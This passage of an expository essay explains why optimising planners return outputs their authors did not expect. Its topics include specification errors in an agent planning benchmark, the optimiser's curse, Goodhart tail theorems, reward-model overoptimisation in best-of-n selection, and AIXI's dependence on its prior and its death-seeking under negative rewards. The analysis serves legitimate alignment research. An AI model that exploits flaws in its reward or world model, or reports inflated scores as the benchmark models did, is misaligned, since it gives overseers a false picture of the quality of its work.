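With further rounds, the allocation approaches 4 hours for each task, which is worth 6. No round's objective includes all three tasks, but the author still has to know how much each task would gain from more time. The author supplies that knowledge between rounds instead of writing it into one objective.

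### A penalty in the wrong place

An objective can also include everything that matters but contain a wrong number. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 107 planning tasks that required them to write their own optimisation program, and used a hidden program to check the results. In one task, a city had to choose among 45 cycling projects to improve access to jobs and services. A destination counted for less the longer it took to reach, with its value falling gradually for the first 20 minutes and more steeply after that.

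Alibaba's model Qwen3.6 Plus set the penalty to zero for the first 20 minutes and then applied the gradual slope up to 40 minutes. Li and colleagues give both values for a 30-minute trip. The other values below follow from the slopes they describe, assuming a zero-minute trip has a weight of 1.

| Travel time | Correct weight | Qwen's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.85 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.70 | 1 |
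| 30 minutes | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Cutting a trip from 20 minutes to 10 therefore added nothing to Qwen's score, and 30-minute trips looked far more valuable than they were. The program used the same formula to rank every change and to check the final plan, so the check couldn't expose the mistake. Qwen's reported score was 300,734,176. Under the correct formula, the same plan scored 204,851,681, while the benchmark's reference plan scored 216,495,022. Another model, Kimi K2.6, matched the reference.

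Qwen's program overstated the value of its plan by 47 per cent, but the plan was only about 5 per cent worse than the reference. Even a badly misstated objective may rank many plans in nearly the right order. The search was heuristic, so some of the shortfall could be due to better plans it never tried, although Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the formula.

A misstated rule can do similar damage by admitting candidates that should be excluded. In a factory task from the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 treated the minimum quantity for each order as optional. It left three orders out of its plan and reported a profit of 12,305.95. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the rule and made a profit of 11,688.09. In a third task, a model reported a score above a proven upper bound, and its plan broke a production limit. A forecaster who can't predict the plan may still be able to bound the score, and a reported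 score above that bound means there is a mistake somewhere.

### Whether patches run out

Each time Dantzig added a limit to rule out a bad menu, the computer found another. Yudkowsky expects this to be the usual pattern with advanced AI. In his example, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. Its author then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds small machines that carry the rest of the water. Arbital calls the pattern "nearest unblocked strategy", because the next-best option is often much like the one just excluded. Molasses replaced bran in this way, apparently because, as Dantzig noted, their nutritional contents were quite similar.

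But the pattern isn't inevitable. After a patch, the planner returns the highest-scoring remaining candidate, so the patch is sure to succeed if a good candidate remains and outscores every remaining bad one. If only a few bad candidates score higher than the best good one, excluding them one at a time is enough. If very many do, each patch has to exclude a large share of them.

In the two-task example, if the author only forbids the planner to give the second task no time at all, the planner can give it one second, and the true value rises only from 3.16 to 3.18. A minimum of four hours raises it to 4.45, and even a poorly judged minimum of eight hours raises it to 4.24. The author needs to know which quantity is missing, but only roughly how much of it to require. Dantzig could also have used this method to avoid eating too much of one food, by setting a maximum for each of the about 500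 foods at the start.

A forecaster can check a patch by applying the earlier test for properties to the property "the output is good". The test needs a description of "bad" that a program can use to calculate an upper bound on the bad candidates' scores, but it doesn't need a list of those candidates.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a mathematical reason to expect patches to fail in complicated settings. They accept that an author can usually patch any single failure after identifying it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list. Their theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the author's wishes an objective must contain for the planner to reach an acceptable average value t:

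bits ≥ D / p, where D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

Here q is slightly above the average value that the planner would achieve with the best objective written without knowing the author's wishes. D grows as q shrinks. Each outcome has an average chance of coming about if a well-informed planner aims for it, and p is the highest of these chances. A small p raises the requirement because any particular good outcome will probably be out of reach, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

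The limit can be modest. If t is one half, q is one in a thousand and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get impossible amounts by supposing that specifying a single acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This makes patching hopeless almost by definition, because no rule can then exclude a whole family of bad outcomes for a shared reason, as a limit on salt does. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that this helps little if the outcomes in a group are all attainable in the same circumstances. But if the planner can always reach a particular group, such as the outcomes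 where it spends at least four hours on the second task, p is 1 and the limit falls to D. The theorem therefore matters most for authors who can't describe what they want in terms of broad groups that the planner can reliably reach.

Authors can also approve candidates instead of forbidding them. If the planner may choose only from options the author has surveyed, it cannot reach a maximum the author didn't foresee, but it also cannot make a discovery like Massalin's. Dantzig's wife, Anne, found a compromise when she grew tired of the daily revisions. She took the good ideas from the computer's menus and put him on a diet she devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

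## Scores that contain errors

An objective can leave nothing out and still be wrong about particular candidates. A charity evaluator that wants to save lives, and scores each programme by the lives it should save, has named the right quantity. But the scores are estimates, so some will be too high and others too low. In symbols,

U(a) = W(a) + X(a),

where U(a) is the score of candidate a, W(a) is its true value and X(a) is the error. The mathematics is the same whether the error comes from the scoring rule or from the predictions behind it.

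As in Dantzig's vinegar example, a forecaster who can read the scores, including the wrong ones, can still work out what the planner will return, but may be wrong about how good that output is.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose every candidate is worth 0 and the errors are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the planner returns the candidate with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest error. Its score therefore overestimates its worth by an average of 0.85 with three candidates and 1.54 with ten.

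James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it needs neither bell curves nor equal true values. Let a* be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate that is truly best. Then

U(a*) − W(a*) ≥ U(a*) − W(b) ≥ U(b) − W(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a*, and the second because a* scores at least as high as b. If the scores are right on average, the last quantity averages 0, so the winner's score is on average either exactly right or too high.

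The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. It averages 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts it at only 6.45 for ten billion. The winning score is also fairly steady. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives it a standard deviation of about 0.35 for 1,000 candidates. A forecaster can therefore predict the winning score quite well in this case, even though the score has no connection with the value of the output.

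The planner overstates the value of its choice most when the candidates' true values are equal. If three candidates are worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the planner picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overstates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are worth −2, 0 and 2, it picks the best one 92 per cent of the time and the average overstatement falls to 0.21. The 2006 paper gave much smaller overstatements, 0.22 and 0.05. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced these figures to a mistake in their simulation.

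Shared errors also weaken the curse. Suppose two equally good candidates each have a score that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high three times out of four, so the winner's score is 0.5 too high on average. If both scores rest on the same mistaken figure, they are too high or too low together, and the winner's score is correct on average.

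### Correcting the scores

When true values vary as well, a high score is evidence of both a good candidate and a lucky error. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each score towards the average true value that one would have expected before doing any estimates. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s and e, then

corrected score = α × score + (1 − α) × average, where α = s² / (s² + e²).

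The corrected score is the average true value of all candidates that would get that estimate. Choosing the candidate with the highest corrected score therefore introduces no further bias.

The blogger titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* tests this correction on imaginary charity programmes. The number of lives saved per programme had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50. That makes α 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives is corrected to 200. In 10,000 simulations, each picking the programme with the highest estimate out of 30, the uncorrected estimate for the chosen programme was typically about 50 lives too high. After the correction, overestimates and underestimates were equally common.

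In that test the correction changed every score in the same way, so it did not change the winner. It can change the winner when some candidates have larger errors than others. In the next test, titotal made half the programmes "speculative", with errors four times as large, which lowered their α to 0.2. A speculative programme with an estimate of 400 then gets a corrected score of 80, and loses to an ordinary one whose estimate of 250 becomes 200. Speculative programmes won 93 per cent of contests without the correction, usually wrongly, and 10 per cent with it. Predicting the planner's choice therefore requires knowing whether it corrects its scores, and by how much.

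It is hard to find s and e because an evaluator sees only the estimates, whose spread combines the two. Treating shared errors as independent also makes the correction too large. GiveWell, Karnofsky's charity evaluator, does not correct explicitly for the curse. According to titotal, however, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to one experiment.

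More candidates help when their true values vary. The table compares the worst case with one in which true values and errors are equally spread out (s and e are both 1, and α is one half).

| Candidates | Winning score, all worth 0 | True value | Winning score, values vary | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

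In the last two columns, the overstatement and the winner's true value both rise as the list grows. However, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that the winner's chance of being the best candidate of all shrinks towards zero.

### Why extreme errors matter most

The steady improvement in that table depends on the shape of the bell curve, which has a light tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so that e^(tx) times that chance grows without limit for every positive t. Financial returns are a familiar example.

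Suppose a candidate scores 20, and true values follow the standard bell curve. If errors follow the same curve, a true value of 10 with an error of 10 is about 10⁴³ times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 20, because two large deviations are far more likely than one twice as large. If errors instead have a heavy tail, in which an error near 20 is one-sixteenth as likely as an error near 10, the candidate is almost certainly an ordinary one with a huge error, because a true value of 10 is still about 10²² times rarer than a true value of 0.

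Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They draw a candidate at random from those scoring above a threshold and let the threshold rise. Choosing the best candidate from an ever longer list leads to the same limits, because the winning score eventually passes any threshold that the scores can reach.

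The theorem on heavy tails applies when the errors are independent of the true values and have a regular kind of heavy tail, and extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected candidate falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, so searching harder eventually does no better than picking at random.

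The theorem on light tails also assumes independence. If the chance of an error above x + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above x as x grows, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidate grows without limit. Bell-curve errors meet this condition, but errors with exponential tails narrowly fail to meet it. If the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ and true values follow the standard bell curve, the selected candidate's average true value levels off at 1.

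True values can have heavy tails too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) summarises earlier findings for independent errors.

| Tail of the true values | Tail of the errors | Effect of selecting ever higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| light | light | true value keeps rising, but the score becomes less informative |
| light | heavy | true value stops rising |
| heavy | light | true value keeps rising and the score stays informative |
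| heavy | heavy | depends on which tail is heavier |

A finite candidate set has a largest error, so its errors do not strictly have a heavy tail. The theorems are still a guide if the errors follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that the search reaches.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which are programs trained on human judgements to score text. They tested two of them on 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words), and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, on another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the theorems concern the tail of the error rather than the tail of the score.

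### Errors that depend on true value

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues show why it matters with an example in which the errors have light tails and average 0 at every level of true value. True values follow the standard bell curve. Candidates worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the planner scores all the others perfectly. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre candidates, because only their scores can be raised by error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average true value as 0. The correct limit is 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest errors to reach a given score, but they are still right that the true value no longer grows without limit.

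Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens when true values and errors follow bell curves but are related. Let a be the variance of the true values (their standard deviation squared), b the variance of the errors, and c the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For a high threshold m, the average true value of the selected candidates is approximately

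m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The fraction is always positive when true values vary more than errors, so selection keeps finding better candidates. It can be negative if errors vary more. For example, it is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so true value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. Light tails alone therefore don't guarantee that selection will help.

When errors are heavy-tailed, selection that would otherwise be useless can become harmful if the errors depend on the true values. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case weak and the harmful case strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which true values are never negative and average 1, and the least valuable candidates tend to have the largest errors. In one version, the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and candidates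 that score above 100 have an average true value of about 1/10,000. With a heavier tail, where the chance is 1/x, that average is higher, at about 1/100. The example is artificial, but it shows that a lighter tail isn't always safer.

### Exact search in machine translation

In one real case, better search made the output of translation software much worse. A neural translation program of the late 2010s wrote one token at a time and gave a probability to each possible next token. A translation's score was the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the end-of-sentence marker. In principle, the program output the translation with the highest score.

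In practice the programs used beam search, a heuristic search that extends a fixed number of partial translations, such as the ten best, and drops the rest. With 32,000 possible tokens, there are more translations of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could score them all. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to do exact search anyway. Every added token multiplies the score by a number below 1, so no translation can score higher than the partial translation it begins with. This gave them the upper bound they needed for branch and bound. They started from the score that beam search had found and tried ending the sentence first at each step, which often raised the best score early and let the search drop more partial translations.

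They translated all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German test. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the highest score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

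The translation with the highest score contained no words for more than half of the sentences, and for almost all English sentences of more than 40 tokens. Three other programs had the same fault. Even the best of them, a highly tuned competition entry, gave an empty translation the highest score for 25.8 per cent of the sentences. Beam search had hidden the problem because it did not find the highest-scoring translation. Moderately wider beams helped, but *Neural Machine Translation*, a 2019 review, shows quality peaking at a beam of 10 and then falling as the translations became too short.

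An empty translation can score higher than a good one. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the program gives each a probability of 0.7, its score is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. The empty translation scores higher if the program gives a probability of just 0.001 to ending the sentence at once. A forecaster who knew the objective and took it literally could have predicted a bias towards short outputs. Users who expected a German sentence were unknowingly relying on the search to miss the optimum.

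Forbidding empty translations didn't remove the bias towards short ones. When Stahlberg and Byrne required the output to be longer than a quarter of the original, many of the highest-scoring translations were still less than half as long as the original. Fixing the output length worked much better. On the half or so of the test set where they could make this comparison, exact search at the length chosen by beam search matched beam search's BLEU of 37.0, and exact search at the length of the human translation reached 37.9. Dividing the logarithm of the score by the length, a common remedy, raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search. Most of the loss in BLEU therefore came from comparing translations of different lengths.

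Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the training method, which leaves the program poor at judging, early in a sentence, how much probability the remaining words will use up. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), others point out that even the most probable outputs are so improbable that small errors can decide which one ranks first.

Yoshida (2023) argues in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a program with perfectly accurate probabilities could rank an empty translation highest. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the training data has an empty translation by mistake, and 10,000 good translations of a sentence share the remaining probability equally. Each good translation then has a probability of about 0.0001, a tenth of that of the empty one. Better training on the same data wouldn't help, because the score would already be correct as a probability, even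 though it is wrong as a measure of quality. Yoshida used exact search to find the most probable output of a given length, and found these outputs more fluent and relevant than the most probable output of any length.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) applied exact search to models from Meta's LLaMA family, which have more than ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the earlier translation programs. The most probable output was still often empty, particularly for open-ended requests. When the most probable output of a model trained to follow instructions was not empty, it was usually a good answer.

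### Best-of-n selection

Language models seldom search for their most probable output. A common alternative is best-of-n selection, in which the model samples n answers at random, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. This is Karnofsky's loop applied to a short list. The search is exhaustive, but the candidates are a random sample, so two runs with the same request and objective can return different answers.

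Best-of-n sampling gives a forecaster an upper limit on how often a given kind of answer can appear, which full exhaustive search does not. If the model gives an answer with some property with probability p, the chance that best-of-n returns such an answer is at most n × p, because at least one of the n draws must have the property. For example, when n is 100, something the model does once in a million answers can appear in at most one in 10,000 outputs, however highly the reward model scores it. The limit rises with n and rules nothing out once n reaches 1/p.

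The same rare answers can make true quality rise and then fall. Suppose the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 correctly, and their true values follow the standard bell curve. The remaining answer is worth 0 but contains a phrase that earns it a score of 10.

| n | Chance that the list includes the flawed answer | Average winning score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.62 | 1.52 |
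| 100 | 10% | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

Drawing more candidates mostly yields better answers up to about 100 draws, but beyond a few hundred it mostly yields the flawed one. With 10,000 draws, the output is almost certain to be the flawed answer, which makes it easier to predict, but only for a forecaster who knows about the flaw. The empty translation was a flawed answer of this kind, which the program would rarely produce by sampling but exact search was sure to find.

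*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that losses of this sort can keep growing with n. In a worst case, best-of-n falls short of a better way of choosing answers by at least

0.95 × √(nε²/32),

where ε measures the reward model's typical error on the answers that the language model gives. Making the list 100 times longer multiplies this minimum loss by ten. The proof uses an answer with a probability of about 3/n, which has a 95 per cent chance of appearing among n draws. If the reward model overstates such an answer by d, this adds only 3d²/n to its average squared error. For a fixed average error, d can therefore grow in proportion to √n. A reward model that looks accurate on ordinary answers may still be badly wrong about answers too rare to affect the average, and a longer list is more likely to include them.

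It is less clear how often real reward models behave like this. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that optimising too hard against small reward models lowered true quality. This seems to conflict with the tail theorems, which imply that quality should keep rising when errors are light-tailed and independent, because Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model also tend to be bad. They also say a stronger search might still find heavy tails, since theirs covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

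## What the planner assumes about the world

Every score in Karnofsky's loop depends on a prediction, and Tallinn worried about the function that makes these predictions. On a single run, a wrong prediction does the same damage as a wrong score. A planner that acts repeatedly also gets results only for the actions it takes, so it may never correct its wrong predictions about the others.

Suppose two planners minimise travel time and can choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Both predict 40 minutes for the tunnel. The first predicts 20 minutes for the bridge, while the second predicts 60 because its model includes roadworks there. The first returns the bridge and the second returns the tunnel, although they have the same objective and candidates.

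A planner that is unsure about the roadworks can average the two predictions. If it gives probability p to a clear bridge, its expected time over the bridge is 60 − 40p minutes, so it takes the bridge when p is above one half. With p at 0.4 it takes the tunnel, which reveals nothing about the bridge, so p is still 0.4 the next day. A planner that considers a whole year of trips would try the bridge once, because a clear bridge would save 20 minutes on every later day. But with a different prior (the probabilities it starts with before any evidence), it might not try the bridge even once, for example if it gives a high probability to a permanent disaster there.

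### Averaging over every computable world

AIXI is an idealised agent that averages over every world a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 as a mathematical theory of general intelligence. It acts in cycles, numbered from 1 to m. In each cycle it takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its action in cycle k in one line. With T in place of his U, which already stands for the objective here, the line is

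aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

It is easiest to read from right to left.

| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | the weight of program q, which is ℓ(q) bits long; each extra bit halves the weight |
| T(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | the universal computer T, running q on these actions, produces exactly these observations and rewards |
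| Σ over q | add the weights of all the programs that do so |
| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | the total reward from now on |
| alternating max and Σ | in each later cycle, take the best action, then average over what could follow it |
| arg max | return the action with the highest average |

AIXI's objective is total reward, and its candidates are all plans for the remaining cycles, including plans that react to what it sees. Its world model is the set of weighted programs, and it learns by dropping each program whose output doesn't match its observations so far. The formula doesn't include a rule for breaking ties between plans.

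As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but another agent may do better in a particular environment.

The weights also depend on T, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose two programs match everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first predicts a reward for pressing a button and the second predicts the same reward for leaving it alone, AIXI presses the button. With a different T, on which the first program is 12 bits long and the second is 10, AIXI leaves the button alone.

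No program can carry out the formula exactly, because some of the programs in the sum run for ever without producing their next output and, as with the Busy Beaver machines, no program can always determine which ones. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, but without being able to determine that it had. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that AIXI as originally defined for an unlimited future isn't even limit-computable.

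Two obstacles make it hard to compute the agent's best action. The first is that when two actions have exactly the same value, their estimated values can keep overtaking each other, so the program may never settle on one. Either action would do, but the program has no easy way to find out that they tie. The second is that the original definition of value assumes the agent survives for ever. With a different definition, an agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit-computable. Hutter reports an approximation that considers far fewer environments and learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple poker game and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

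### A prior for every policy

A forecaster who knew only that AIXI maximises reward could say little about what it would do, even with unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter prove this for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). A policy gives an action for every possible history, and its value is a weighted average of its expected rewards. The proof allows any prior that gives every environment in AIXI's class positive weight.

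By the theorem, for every computable policy π and every ε > 0, some admissible prior makes AIXI follow π for as long as π's expected value stays above ε. At each of those steps, π's action is the only optimal one, so the tie rule makes no difference.

The proof builds the prior as follows.

1. Start with an ordinary mixture of all the environments, ξ.
2. Add an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but pays 0 for ever once the agent departs from it.
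3. Give ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Every environment in ξ keeps some weight, so the new prior is admissible.

While AIXI follows π, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If AIXI departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so

value of departing ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε < value of following π.

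With ε at 0.01, AIXI assigns the penalty a probability of about 99 per cent. It therefore values departing from π at no more than 0.0099, even if departing would bring the highest possible reward for ever. AIXI never departs, so it never discovers that there is no penalty.

For example, suppose AIXI earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third digit right. Under the prior built for π, AIXI scores an average of one third per digit, while guessing at random would score one half. If AIXI's lifetime has a fixed end, the result extends to every policy, including those that no program can carry out.

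Another of their priors makes all policies tie. Suppose AIXI has two actions, and every program on the computer T begins with one extra bit for each cycle of AIXI's life. A 1 swaps the effects of the two actions in that cycle, and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Both values have the same weight, so AIXI expects the same reward from either action, and the tie-breaking rule determines every action it takes.

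A forecaster who doesn't know the prior therefore can't rule out any policy that earns even a modest reward. The forecaster can't safely predict the score either, because the expected reward of an AIXI with a badly chosen prior, measured with a standard prior, can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any agent could get. The theorem still leaves one kind of forecast possible, because AIXI learns to predict the value of the policy it is following.

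Pure prediction doesn't have this weakness. When a predictor uses the same weighting of programs to guess the next item in a computable sequence, changing T changes the bound on its number of errors only by a constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves a related guarantee for trained predictors, in which changing T also alters only the constants. A predictor sees the right answer after each wrong guess, even if it gave that answer little weight, but an agent gets no such correction for an action it never takes.

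### Better priors and more exploration

The theorem shows that bad priors exist, but not that they are common, and Leike and Hutter regard the computers behind them as unnatural. Requiring a natural computer could exclude these priors. One attempt to define "natural" ranked computers by how briefly each could simulate the others, but the stable distribution this required does not exist.

One could instead require that the chosen computer and some standard computer can each simulate the other with a short program. This would exclude fewer computers than one might hope. To simulate the chosen computer, the standard one needs a program long enough to describe π, which can be short if π is "do nothing". The chosen computer needs only seven bits to simulate the standard one when ε is 0.01. The requirement also doesn't specify which computer should be the standard.

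Restricting the environments can work better. If the agent can recover from every mistake and looks far enough ahead, its value approaches the best possible. An agent that maximises only the next reward also avoids the problem, because predicted punishment in later cycles doesn't affect its choices. Such an AIXI succeeds in the sequence task. Both solutions rely on strong assumptions about the world or the objective.

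Adding exploration reduces the influence of the prior without anyone having to choose a better one. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If ε is 0.01 in the proof's prior, about one draw in a hundred would be an environment without the penalty. If the agent then departs from π and receives any reward above 0, it has refuted ν. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that the method's expected value approaches the best value still attainable.

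The qualification "still attainable" matters because the agent may already have fallen into a trap it can't leave. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under a mild assumption about rewards, an agent with a strong guarantee of this sort eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible. Exploration makes the agent's long-run value depend less on the prior, but a forecaster who knows the prior exactly can no longer be sure of the next action, because the agent draws it partly at random.

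### Rewards below zero

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it sees and does nothing more. Death adds nothing to the total reward, so it has a value of 0, although the objective doesn't specify that value.

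Adding a constant to every reward can reverse the planner's choices, although it normally changes none of them because it shifts the value of every plan equally. Suppose an agent can carry on with an average reward of 0.5, or take an action that certainly kills it. Dying is worth 0, so the agent carries on. If the programmer subtracts 1 from every reward, carrying on is worth −0.5 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself.

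Martin and colleagues prove two results about an agent that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever some other action is worth more than 0. If every reward is negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death as soon as one is available. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, so that an AI would kill itself once it became capable enough, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

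AIXI's estimate of its risk of death is biased by its own survival. Each time it survives a danger, the evidence favours an environment without that danger. Only its death could be evidence against such an environment, and it can't learn from that. Its estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes therefore falls towards zero, whatever the true risk. It may still assign a high probability of death to actions it has avoided, such as jumping off a cliff.

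Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next rather than as death. The planner then considers every way of assigning that probability and uses the one with the lowest value. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ. They give the values in the first row below, and the others follow from their definitions.

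| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| death | 1 | 2/3 | safe |
| death, after subtracting 1 from each reward | 0 | 1/3 | risky |
| ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | risky |
| ignorance, after subtracting 1 from each reward | 0 | 1/3 | risky |

If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst outcome is the lowest possible reward in every later cycle. Adding a constant to every reward shifts that lowest reward too, so it no longer affects the choice. The drawback of the third row is that a planner that expects a reward of at least 1 whatever happens takes a risk that would be foolish if the interaction really did end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually corresponds to a chance of death, and they add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. A forecaster who knows every reward still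 needs to know which interpretation the programmer chose.

### A planner inside its own world

AIXI exchanges signals with its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game. The game can end, but nothing in it can change how the player thinks. A real planner runs on a computer in the world it is predicting, where a power surge or one of its own actions could damage its program. AIXI's formula assumes that it will go on choosing the best action in every later cycle, so AIXI can represent such damage only as a change in what it observes or as a complete stop.

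AIXI also has no exact model of itself. Its hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute what AIXI will do, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct remedy, which they call joint AIXI. It uses a single mixture of programs to predict both its own actions and its observations, so it treats each action as evidence about the world. Suppose two programs are equally likely. The first predicts that the agent will press a button with probability 0.9, and always gives a reward of 1. The second predicts a press with probability 0.1, and always gives a reward of 0. Pressing doesn't affect the reward in either world, so ordinary AIXI is indifferent. Joint AIXI presses, because its estimate of the reward is 0.9 if it presses and 0.1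 if it doesn't.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a trivial environment in which each observation repeats the last action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to all the observations together falls to zero. However, an adversary has to choose the actions, and no program could generate them. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would fail in practice. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 is enough for it to learn every environment without randomness.

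They prefer another version, reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can query an oracle that answers questions about machines that also use the oracle. The hypotheses can therefore describe worlds that contain the agent, and the agent no longer has to treat its own actions as an adversary's choices. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computing power, so it leaves open how a planner with a finite computer should model itself.

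### Plans that exploit a learned model

Planners used in practice often learn their world models from recorded data. Such a model tends to be reliable for action sequences like those in the data, but much less reliable for others. The planner searches for the sequence with the highest predicted total reward, or return, so by the optimiser's curse it favours sequences whose return the model overestimates. Each prediction also builds on the one before, so errors can grow along the sequence. Researchers compare the resulting plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model.

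Overestimating every plan by the same amount doesn't change which one the planner chooses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation as an inversion of values, in which one option has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether some kinds of search exploit a learned model more than others. Sampling planners try many action sequences and concentrate on the more promising ones. Gradient-based planners repeatedly adjust a sequence in the direction the model predicts will improve it, which might lead them to the model's errors. For each executed plan, the researchers subtracted the actual return from the return the model had predicted. They left out the last 299 steps of each episode because too much of the return would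 have been unseen.

| Steps planned ahead | Average overestimate, lowest to highest planner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

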